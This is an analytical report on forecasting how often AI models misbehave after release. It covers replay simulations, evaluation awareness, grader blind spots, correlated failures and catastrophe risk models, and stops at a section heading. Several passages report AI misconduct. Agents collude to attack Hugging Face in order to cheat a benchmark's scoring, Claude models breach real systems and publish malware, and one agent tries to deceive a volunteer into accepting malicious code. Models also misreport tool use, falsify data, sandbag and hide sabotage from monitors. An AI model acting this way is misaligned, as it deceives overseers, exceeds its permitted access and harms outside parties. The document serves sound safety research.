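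The two methods differ more on individual behaviours. The following rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
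| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly how much more often GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results. But it also predicted that fabricated facts would become half as common, when they actually became more common. The registered score gives most weight to common behaviours, so this one error was enough to make the simulation score worse on average than a forecast that reused the previous model's rates. Extremist content became about five times as common, but the simulation's advantage on that behaviour counts for only about a seventieth as much as its disadvantage on fabricated facts. This kind of score is therefore of limited use for judging forecasts of rare but serious behaviour.

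For 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's estimate was closer to the real rate than the previous model's rate was. This was true for only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't pick the better method for each behaviour in advance, because it doesn't know which rates will change this much. A large predicted change might be a clue, but OpenAI acknowledges that even occasional large errors make it hard to tell a real warning from a fault in the simulation.

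The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation put the rate at 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer who trusted the forecast would have thought the problem had nearly disappeared, when it had become three times as common. Williams and colleagues say errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

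### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated conditions differ from the real product's, or because users talk to the new model differently. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could separate these two sources of error by having it answer its own users' conversations again in the simulation:

- Any difference between the rate in these simulated replies and the rate in GPT-5.4's real replies comes from the simulated conditions, because the model and the conversations are the same.
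- Any difference between GPT-5.4's simulated replies to its own conversations and its simulated replies to GPT-5.2's comes from the conversations, because the model and the conditions are the same.

The simulated conditions caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If the conditions had been perfect, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Errors from the simulated conditions can also partly cancel the other errors, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation was realistic.

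The researchers suspect that the main fault was in the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this. If they are right, the largest errors were an engineering problem, which is encouraging, but only new forecasts can show how much the fix helps. Before a release, a developer can check the replay conditions by having the current model answer its own past conversations again and comparing the new replies with the originals.

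The age of the conversations may also matter. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to cover a wide range of uses, but later concluded that the most recent conversations might have been better. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week with one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so users may not have caused all of this variation. A difference between two models can therefore come partly from measuring them in different weeks.

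### Simulating tools for coding agents

Conditions are hardest to reproduce for agents. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading and changing files or contacting other systems. Each result depends on the state of those files and systems at the time, which is often impossible to recreate exactly. An unreleased model working on live systems could leak data or damage files during the test.

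Williams and colleagues had another language model make up the tool results instead. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to its coding agent, with GPT-5.4 imitating the tools and GPT-5.5, then unreleased, doing the work. The imitator had four aids:

- a record of the original task, so that it could return the same result for the same tool call and reproduce temporary failures
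- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands safely
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, real and simulated versions of the same final stretch of work and asked which was real. Without the aids, the judge picked the simulated version as real 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

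This judge couldn't tell the two apart, but a different judge might. The researchers improved both the judge's and the imitator's instructions over eight rounds, which makes the test harder to pass. But the judge and the imitator were the same model and could share blind spots. The record of the original task helps least when the new model takes a very different approach from the old one, and new kinds of misbehaviour may be most likely in those cases.

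A more direct check is whether the simulation reproduces known rates of misbehaviour. When GPT-5.4 redid its own tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real use, and OpenAI describes the differences as "just about, within error bars". The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. OpenAI did not report how this forecast compared with GPT-5.5's later behaviour, so the evidence for coding agents supports the simulation's realism more than its predictive accuracy.

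### Whether the model could tell it was a test

If a model recognises a test and behaves better because of it, the forecast will be too low. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in three ways, using GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from a test. They also searched the chain of thought for statements that someone was testing the model's alignment, and for "metagaming", a broader category covering any reasoning about how others oversee or grade the model.

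| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Mentions an alignment test in its reasoning | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The standard tests were easy for the copy to spot. Its reasoning cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Some of the real conversations it wrongly labelled as tests came from users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

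The figures for real and simulated conversations are close, but a model might still be able to tell them apart. The researchers asked whether each conversation was a test, but didn't ask the model to pick out the simulated ones from a mixture. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own earlier conversations, whereas in a real forecast the new model continues its predecessor's conversations and might notice that the earlier replies aren't in its own style.

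Both kinds of explicit reasoning about tests were also slightly rarer in simulation than in real use. One commenter in the paper's forum discussion suggested that unexpected tool errors make models suspect a test, and that simulations without imitated tools contain fewer such errors. If so, the lower rates in simulation are partly a sign that the simulation is less realistic.

### Public conversations for outside auditors

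Outside researchers can't normally see a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data to 2.44 with WildChat. Their WildChat-based predictions of which of two models would show less of a behaviour were right 63.9% of the time.

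Auditors also usually can't read a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the deception-related behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this test to five OpenAI models. The correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about the real rate, even though people wrote those conversations years before the model existed. An auditor could therefore use old public conversations to find a new fault in a new model.

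Forecast errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task, than for the others. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations in the test have at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting, so the conversations rarely put a model in the situations where an agent's problems arise.

Public conversations also let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of those models were also tested with Petri, an Anthropic tool that puts models in artificial scenarios designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked the 11 models in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.97).

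The agreement could mean that failures in everyday conversations reveal something about a model's tendency towards more dangerous ones. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that common faults, such as made-up facts or badly judged refusals, may account for the Petri scores too. They don't know which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI model acting as a judge might favour other OpenAI models. Switching to a different OpenAI judge barely changed the ranking, but both judges could share the same bias.

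### Forecasts in system cards

OpenAI first included forecasts of this kind, which it called a pilot, in the GPT-5.4 system card. It estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with its harassment policy, which implies 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. It expected the real rate to be lower because the simulation left out the other safeguards around the model. Williams and colleagues later measured a rate of 63.4 per 100,000. Their revised simulation had forecast 36.5, which was further from the measured rate than the original forecast.

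OpenAI used the forecasts mainly to check for serious deterioration, and concluded that GPT-5.4 was unlikely to cause "very significant increases" in disallowed or misaligned behaviour. Williams and colleagues later reported that replies misstating or inventing tool results had become about three times as common as with GPT-5.2. OpenAI had not said how large an increase would count as very significant, so it is hard to say whether its conclusion was wrong.

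OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) contains the next set of forecasts, including about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies. This time OpenAI also ran the check on the current model, GPT-5.4. The model's simulated replies to its own conversations showed different rates from its real ones, and OpenAI warned that the method was "still experimental" and sometimes had significant biases. The simulation also predicted more fabricated facts from GPT-5.5, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations was causing false alarms, and promised to investigate.

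In their forum post, Williams and colleagues argue that safety evaluations should be forecasts that are scored after release. They published a scorecard for GPT-5.4 with results for every behaviour, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one for the GPT-5.5 forecasts. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the changes to the simulation have made it more accurate.

### New and very rare failures

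A developer can also search the simulated replies for behaviours it wasn't tracking. According to Williams and colleagues, calculator hacking was the only significant new form of misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, and their automated search would have found it before GPT-5.1's release. But they ran the search after the release, and calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study. Finding it is therefore weak evidence that the search would find rarer behaviours, and Williams and colleagues themselves describe the evidence as limited.

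They had also predicted that no new kind of misalignment would appear in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. A behaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times in 700,000 real conversations, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The search found nothing new, which fits the prediction. But the calculation assumes that the search finds every behaviour that appears at least ten times. Even if it does, a behaviour just below the predicted limit could occur about 70,000 times a day at ChatGPT's volume in mid-2025.

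Old conversations also can't show how a model will behave when people start using it for things its predecessor couldn't do. Williams and colleagues caution that their results provide little evidence about a sudden jump in what models can do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes such a case. The company had given some employees access to a model designed for very long tasks, then paused that access because the model failed in ways that existing evaluations had not caught.

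For behaviours that do occur in ordinary conversations, OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, for example, will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%. They suggest future versions could oversample the conversations most likely to go wrong, but have not yet tested this.

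## When the test does not match the deployment

Even a forecast based on a perfect sample will be wrong if the deployment differs from the test. Premise 2, that the two match, can fail in five ways. Users may change what they ask for, a new model may get tools that its predecessor lacked, attackers may adapt to the new model's defences, the model may recognise tests and act differently in them, or the grader may be unable to detect the failure. Testers can correct some of these mismatches by collecting more data or reweighting their results, but others cannot be fixed statistically.

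### Changes in use

Reweighting works when users ask for the same kinds of thing in different proportions. If each kind of query k makes up a share wₖ of the traffic and shows the behaviour at rate pₖ, the overall behaviour rate is

Σ wₖpₖ.

Suppose coding tasks are 10% of the traffic, and a model shows a behaviour in 1 in 1,000 coding tasks and 1 in 100,000 other queries. The overall rate is 10.9 per 100,000. If coding grows to 30% of the traffic, the overall rate rises to 30.7 per 100,000, although the model is the same. A tester can calculate the new figure from the same two rates and the new proportions.

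A test can't measure how often a model fails on a kind of query that the test left out. If such queries make up a share ε of the deployment, and the model fails on them at an unknown rate q, they add εq to the overall failure rate. Since q could be as high as 1, a tester who wants to guarantee a rate below one in a million must know that fewer than one query in a million is of an untested kind. Data from real traffic will eventually include these queries, but often only after release.

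OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a deployment simulation based on 54,218 tasks that OpenAI employees had given the company's coding agent. OpenAI treats the results mainly as a guide to risk inside the company, because outside use differs. Reweighting the tasks to match outside use could correct for this difference only for the kinds of task that both employees and customers set.

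### New tools and new abilities

When a model gets a new tool, a familiar request can lead to actions that don't appear in any earlier record. Reweighting those records can't account for such actions, so the developer needs new data from tests with the tool. The tools can also change after release. Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to the model's system card covering "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Simulations of single coding tasks are weak evidence of how such agents will behave.

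A jump in ability has much the same effect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol did not take control of the network in any run. Its successor, Astra, and Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed. Both designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. A tester who extrapolated from Sol's results would have forecast a success rate near zero for the later models.

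Even that test didn't match the conditions AISI had intended, because a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were on duty, so the result measures what the models can do rather than how often they would do it in ordinary use.

### Attackers who adapt

Attackers choose their next query after seeing the model's last answer, so no fixed distribution describes their queries. OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks that other models had written to get past earlier GPT models. As OpenAI expected, the earlier models refused less often than Astra, because the prompts were designed to beat them. This kind of comparison favours the newest model. As a partial check, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to generate Astra's training data.

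A better measure is how often the model resists every one of a fixed number of attempts by an attacker. Gray Swan, a security company, tested agents against 1,810 prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. On OpenAI's test, Astra resisted 99.79% of individual injections. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts.

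More data from stronger attackers helps, but it mainly shows how much effort an attack takes. The failure rate in deployment also depends on how many people attack, how long they persist and whether they share what works. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A discovery like that can raise the failure rate for every user who copies it, and forecasters cannot use any sample of earlier attacks to predict when it will come.

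### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave a near-final version of Astra a simulated research task. The model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained what harm false data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its falsification rate with that prompt is 1.5 in 10,000.

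But Astra's reasoning often included statements that it was being evaluated. At a high reasoning setting, this happened in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At Astra's maximum setting, it happened in 50.6%. Apollo, which had only three days to test the model, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about its alignment.

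A simple calculation gives an idea of how much recognition could hide. Suppose a model recognises the test in a share a of runs and never misbehaves in them. If the runs are otherwise alike, its rate when it doesn't recognise the test is

observed rate / (1 − a).

With a at 50.6%, the correction only doubles the rate, from 0.17% to 0.34%. If a is 99%, the correction is a factor of 100, and if the model recognises every test, no correction is possible. When asked, GPT-5.2 had classified nearly all of OpenAI's standard tests as tests. Counting how often a model mentions being tested in its reasoning therefore gives only a lower limit on a, and the true correction could be much larger than one based on that count.

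OpenAI made a similar correction in its simulation of coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. Astra received 53% fewer flags for severe misbehaviour than Sol across all the tasks, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness. Awareness stated in the reasoning therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated awareness could.

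Running the same test more times only gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in that test. It is more useful to vary how real the situation looks. Anthropic did this after finding four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

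In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and it published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the record with stronger evidence that the systems were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified its target as a real company and attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise.

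These incidents suggest that a model may also mistake real systems for simulated ones and behave worse, which is the reverse of the usual worry about evaluation awareness. Mythos 5 wrote that nothing was real while it was attacking real systems, so it is risky to dismiss bad behaviour in a simulation because the model wrote the same thing.

### Failures the grader cannot see

Many graders for deception rely on the model's chain of thought, which may be getting less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls what its reasoning contains better than Sol does, and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without detection, and it could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and stresses that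 these findings come largely from such tests.

When OpenAI told Astra in one evaluation that a monitor would read its reasoning, the model sometimes wrote disproportionately little. Astra can also do more without written reasoning. AISI's tests suggest the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold.

Testers can correct for ordinary grading mistakes. If a grader catches a share s of failures and wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses, then

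true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f).

Checking a sample by hand gives estimates of s and f, and a larger sample makes them more precise. But this works only if the people checking can recognise the failures. If a model conceals some failures well enough to deceive them as well as the grader, they will overestimate s, and the corrected rate will be too low. Testers can plant failures to see how many the grader catches, but a model's own concealed failures may be harder to spot.

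A change in s can also distort a comparison between models. In the simulation of coding tasks, a monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance. But the two models could have failed equally often if the share of failures the monitor caught was only 47% as large for Astra as for Sol. OpenAI's monitoring results don't establish a drop that large in ordinary coding work, but they make it harder to rule out.

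The problem is worst for subtle failures. OpenAI expects many highly destructive actions to be obvious even without access to the model's reasoning, whereas deliberately poor research can look like an honest mistake. Yet a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the action is serious. Anthropic tried several monitors on the records of its incidents. One kind that reads the chain of thought missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the systems were simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

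To catch what graders miss, evaluators need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own account. For example, AISI discovered an incident in its own tests (described below) because its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems.

### Failures with a shared cause

A forecast with the right average failure rate can still be misleading about the danger if failures happen together. Suppose agents fail in one run in 100,000 on average and a company carries out a million runs, so the expected number of failures is ten. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 99.995%. If a single cause makes either every run fail or none, there is a 99.999% chance that none fails and a one-in-100,000 chance that all million do.

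Real deployments probably fall between these extremes. The table shows what happens if the runs form equal groups and every run in a group has the same outcome.

| Runs that share a cause | Number of groups | Chance of any failure | Typical number of failures if any occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 99.995% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.001% | 1 million |

Copies of a model can fail together because they have the same weights and often the same instructions and software, and they may meet the same jailbreak or communicate with each other. If harm simply adds up, the expected harm is the same in every row. But people may be able to contain ten separate failures and not a million simultaneous ones, so the harm per failure can grow with the number of failures that happen at once.

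Shared causes also make tests less informative. Suppose a million test runs, divided equally among 50 environments, produce no failures. If the environment alone decides whether a model fails, the tester has 50 independent observations, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 6% instead of three in a million. In less extreme cases, statisticians estimate the effective number of observations as

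n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where n is the total number of runs, m is the number in each environment, and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same environment. Even if ρ is only 0.01, the million runs are worth about 5,000 independent ones. A tester would then learn more from extra environments than from extra runs in the same ones.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of difficult hacking tasks. The agents ran on several models, including Sol, and OpenAI intended each agent to work in isolation. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts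 AI models and datasets. METR concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked so that they could cheat.

The failure rate depends on which agents are counted. About 58% of the agents that communicated joined the attack. Among all the agents launched, the share was somewhere between 1% and 7%, a wide range because the total is known only to be in the tens of thousands. Both rates are far above those considered in the earlier sections, which were one in a million or lower.

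The 700 agents were also far from independent. Many had unknowingly received impossible tasks, which gave them the same reason to cheat. They also shared information and took on work from each other. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. METR found that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. For estimating a rate, this was closer to one failure than to 700, but it did more damage than the agents could have done separately.

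Other agents had set up a separate message board about five hours before the exchange began, so the behaviour probably wasn't a freak event that depended on one unusual agent's decision to start it.

Tests that OpenAI designed afterwards also suggest that the conduct was common. On the benchmark's hardest tasks, with production safeguards off and reasoning effort at maximum, Sol mounted a substantial attack on a planted, out-of-bounds target in 55.4% of runs. In another test, on a message board that encouraged misconduct, it followed the improper instructions in 52% of runs. Astra did neither in any run. OpenAI chose and revised the situations to provoke misbehaviour, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary use. But at these rates, a modest number of runs would have exposed Sol's behaviour if OpenAI had tested these conditions before the breach.

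METR's evidence has limits. Its researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records and found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

### Rare events or untested conditions

Anthropic's incidents show how the same conduct can look extremely rare or very common. It searched its records for similar cases and later recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation:

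| Runs counted | Runs with serious unauthorised actions |
|---|---|
| About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 7, or one in 69 million |
| About 141,000 cybersecurity transcripts with possible internet access | 6, or one in 23,500 |
| Mythos 5 in the simulated replication | about 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in the same replication | about 30% |

The misbehaviour was common under the conditions that led to the incidents, but those conditions were rare. If more people give agents hard tasks and open internet access, the overall rate of misbehaviour could rise quickly without any change in the model. Anthropic acknowledges that it got no warning from its testing before release, and that it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality.

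AISI's incident also came from a cybersecurity exercise, which AISI ran 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to deceive a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, and the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

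If the runs were independent, 10 failures in 122 would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15%. But most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and later agents reused accounts and files it left behind, so the true uncertainty is greater. The failure rate also varied by model. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models did so in none of 44.

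AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It had accepted that risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough. OpenAI notes that the instructions defined which networks the agents could attack but didn't explain how they could use the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task appear impossible within the rules. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the information they needed to solve the task properly.

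Milder misconduct was already known to be common. A week before AISI discovered the incident, it had reported that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

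AISI then used what it had learned from real incidents to build a test for Astra, a simulated cybersecurity challenge in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, with its cyber safeguards off, Astra completed an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

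A small change in the wording of the instructions changed the rate greatly. In the figures that OpenAI published earlier that month, which may come from a different version of the test, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in two of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly.

Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks and on the planted target, but worse in AISI's simulation. One possible reason is that Astra is more capable, so it may complete attacks that Sol would abandon or get wrong. Another is simulation awareness, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results. Whatever the reason, a developer can't assume that a model that misbehaves less often in one setting will do so in another. This makes forecasts less useful even for comparing a new model with its predecessor.

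Detecting the behaviour in these cases did not require a method for estimating one-in-a-million probabilities. If a model misbehaves 30% of the time in certain conditions, ten runs in those conditions have a 97% chance of showing it at least once. Testers had either not thought to test the relevant conditions or had tested them only where the model could reach real systems. AISI's method depends on knowing about past incidents, and Help Net Security quotes AISI as saying that finding new kinds of failure "remains an urgent and open technical question".

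The incidents came to light within a few months, so they are probably examples of common behaviour. A failure that occurs once in a billion runs would probably not have appeared yet, so the incidents are not evidence that very rare failures are unimportant.

### Harm before release

All these forecasts are meant to inform the decision to release a model, but the breach happened before that point for at least one of the models involved. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that testing before release comes too late for some risks. Someone could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue unintended goals during training or internal use. METR accepts that such testing prevents many harms but wants developers to test earlier, forecast abilities before training, and monitor internal use.

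Events in 2026 have strengthened the argument. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* notes that neither the Hugging Face breach nor another incident OpenAI disclosed the same week involved a publicly available version. In the other incident, an unreleased model published its benchmark results online against instructions. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, but according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour emerged only in later, monitored use.

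One reply is that developers can simulate internal use as well. OpenAI's simulation for Astra used employees' own coding tasks, and the company now requires a model to pass alignment evaluations before it is widely available internally. Internal use may be easier to forecast than public use, since the company knows its employees and keeps records of their tasks.

This reply works better for ordinary work than for the activities that led to the incidents, because the simulation covered coding tasks, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity evaluation. A developer has to run a model to test it, so the test itself can cause harm unless the surrounding systems contain the model. Forecasting the model's behaviour also doesn't reduce the risk of theft.

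The simulation is also too small to rule out rare disasters. It produced no flags at the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Even if the monitor catches every case and the tasks are independent, the rule of three applied to 54,218 tasks gives an upper bound of one such action in 18,000 tasks. At that rate, a company whose agents carried out a million such tasks before the model's release would expect about 55 of these actions.

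## From the rate of a behaviour to the probability of a catastrophe

A developer that knew a model's behaviour rate exactly would still not know how many people the model would hurt. Premise 3 is that analysts can convert a behaviour rate into an amount of harm or a probability of serious harm. To do that, they have to define the harm, trace the steps that lead to it and quantify each step. Researchers have measured very few of these steps, most of which depend on people and institutions outside the developer's control.

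### What counts as a catastrophe

The word "catastrophe" covers events of very different sizes. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, an interview about AI-enabled terrorism, the computer scientist Stephen Casper says that some frontier AI laws set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, summarise California's Senate Bill 53 as covering risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Their summary leaves out serious injuries, so a chemical attack that killed ten people and badly injured 60 would count as a catastrophe on Casper's wording but not on theirs.

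The main forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) concern an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. That is more than 800 million people, about 16 million times the legal figure of 50. The institute also forecasts harms between these two sizes, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage.

These definitions also equate a death with different amounts of damage. The institute's figures treat one death as equivalent to $2.2 million of damage, while a law with thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion implies $20 million per death. Under such a law, a cyberattack that does enough financial damage can be a catastrophe even if it hurts nobody. A forecast of a "2% chance of an AI catastrophe" therefore means little unless the forecaster specifies the event.

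### From a harmful answer to a harm

A harmful answer causes damage only if it is correct and adds something new, and someone acts on it and gets past the defences in their way. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues call a model's capabilities sources of risk rather than risks. Any of these steps can fail, as in AISI's incident, when a volunteer refused an agent's malicious code.

A simple risk model for misuse multiplies four factors:

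expected extra harm per year = N × a × (s₁ − s₀) × D

Each year, N people attempt an attack and turn to the model, which gives each of them usable help with probability a. An attempt succeeds with probability s₁ with that help and s₀ without it, and a success causes damage D on average.

In an invented example, 100 people a year attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people, and the model helps ten of them. Its help raises their chance of success from one in 10,000 to three in 10,000. The model then adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.0002 = 0.002 successful attacks a year, which on average is one every 500 years, or two deaths a year.

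The behaviour rate enters this formula only through a, and it must first be converted from a rate per request to the share of attackers who get help. A model that complies with 1% of dangerous requests will help about 63% of attackers who each make 100 independent attempts. This calculation uses the rate among dangerous requests, which is much higher than the rate across all traffic.

The baseline s₀ is also hard to estimate, because it covers everything else the attacker could use, including other AI models. Casper says anyone can find about 15,000 models on Hugging Face that users have altered to remove their refusals. As those models improve, s₀ rises, and the harm one more release adds may shrink even as the total danger grows.

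N, the number of would-be attackers, can change too. Suppose news of the model's capabilities attracts another 100, and the model again helps one in ten. Successful attacks rise from 0.01 a year without the model to 0.024 with it. This increase is seven times as large as when N stayed the same, but the model's answers are no more dangerous, and no test of the model would reveal the difference.

The chain is different when an agent misbehaves without anyone asking it to. It starts with the number of runs and the behaviour rate, then takes in the chance that containment and other people's defences fail, and ends with the damage. Because the behaviour rate is a direct input, the forecasts in the earlier sections are closer to what an analyst needs. The chance that defences fail is still a guess for any attack nobody has seen.

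### How uncertainty multiplies

Suppose a risk model has five factors, and each is uncertain threefold, meaning that the true value very probably lies between a third of the best estimate and three times it. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale the spread grows with the square root of the number of factors, and the product is uncertain by a factor of

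3^√5 ≈ 12.

If all five errors are in the same direction, none of them cancel and the factor is 3⁵ = 243. When each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the exponent for k factors is √(k + k(k − 1)ρ). The table applies this to a model whose best estimate is one catastrophe every 500 years.

| Errors in the five factors | Uncertainty in the product | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12-fold | one in 43 years to one in 5,800 |
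| Correlation of 0.5 | 70-fold | one in 7 years to one in 35,000 |
| All in the same direction | 243-fold | one in 2 years to one in 120,000 |

Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models treat their factors as independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. For example, a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping malware evade detection. Estimating the correlations is hard because there are so many. Five factors form 10 pairs, and ten factors form 45.

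The least certain factor tends to dominate the uncertainty in the product. If one factor is uncertain 50-fold, the other four are uncertain threefold, and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain about 90-fold. Knowing the other four factors exactly would only reduce that to 50-fold. A precise behaviour rate therefore helps little when an analyst has no idea how many people will attempt an attack.

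Wide uncertainty also raises the mean above the median. If the errors are normally distributed on a log scale, with 95% ranges as wide as those in the table, the mean of the product is about twice its median when the errors are independent and about 50 times its median when they are perfectly correlated. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay on catastrophe from out-of-control AI, Bates argues that means are misleading when the probabilities in a chain are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. That is fair if the aim is to describe the most likely state of the world, but a developer still needs the mean to estimate expected harm. The mean depends mostly on the upper tail, where there is the least evidence.

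### One link measured in a laboratory

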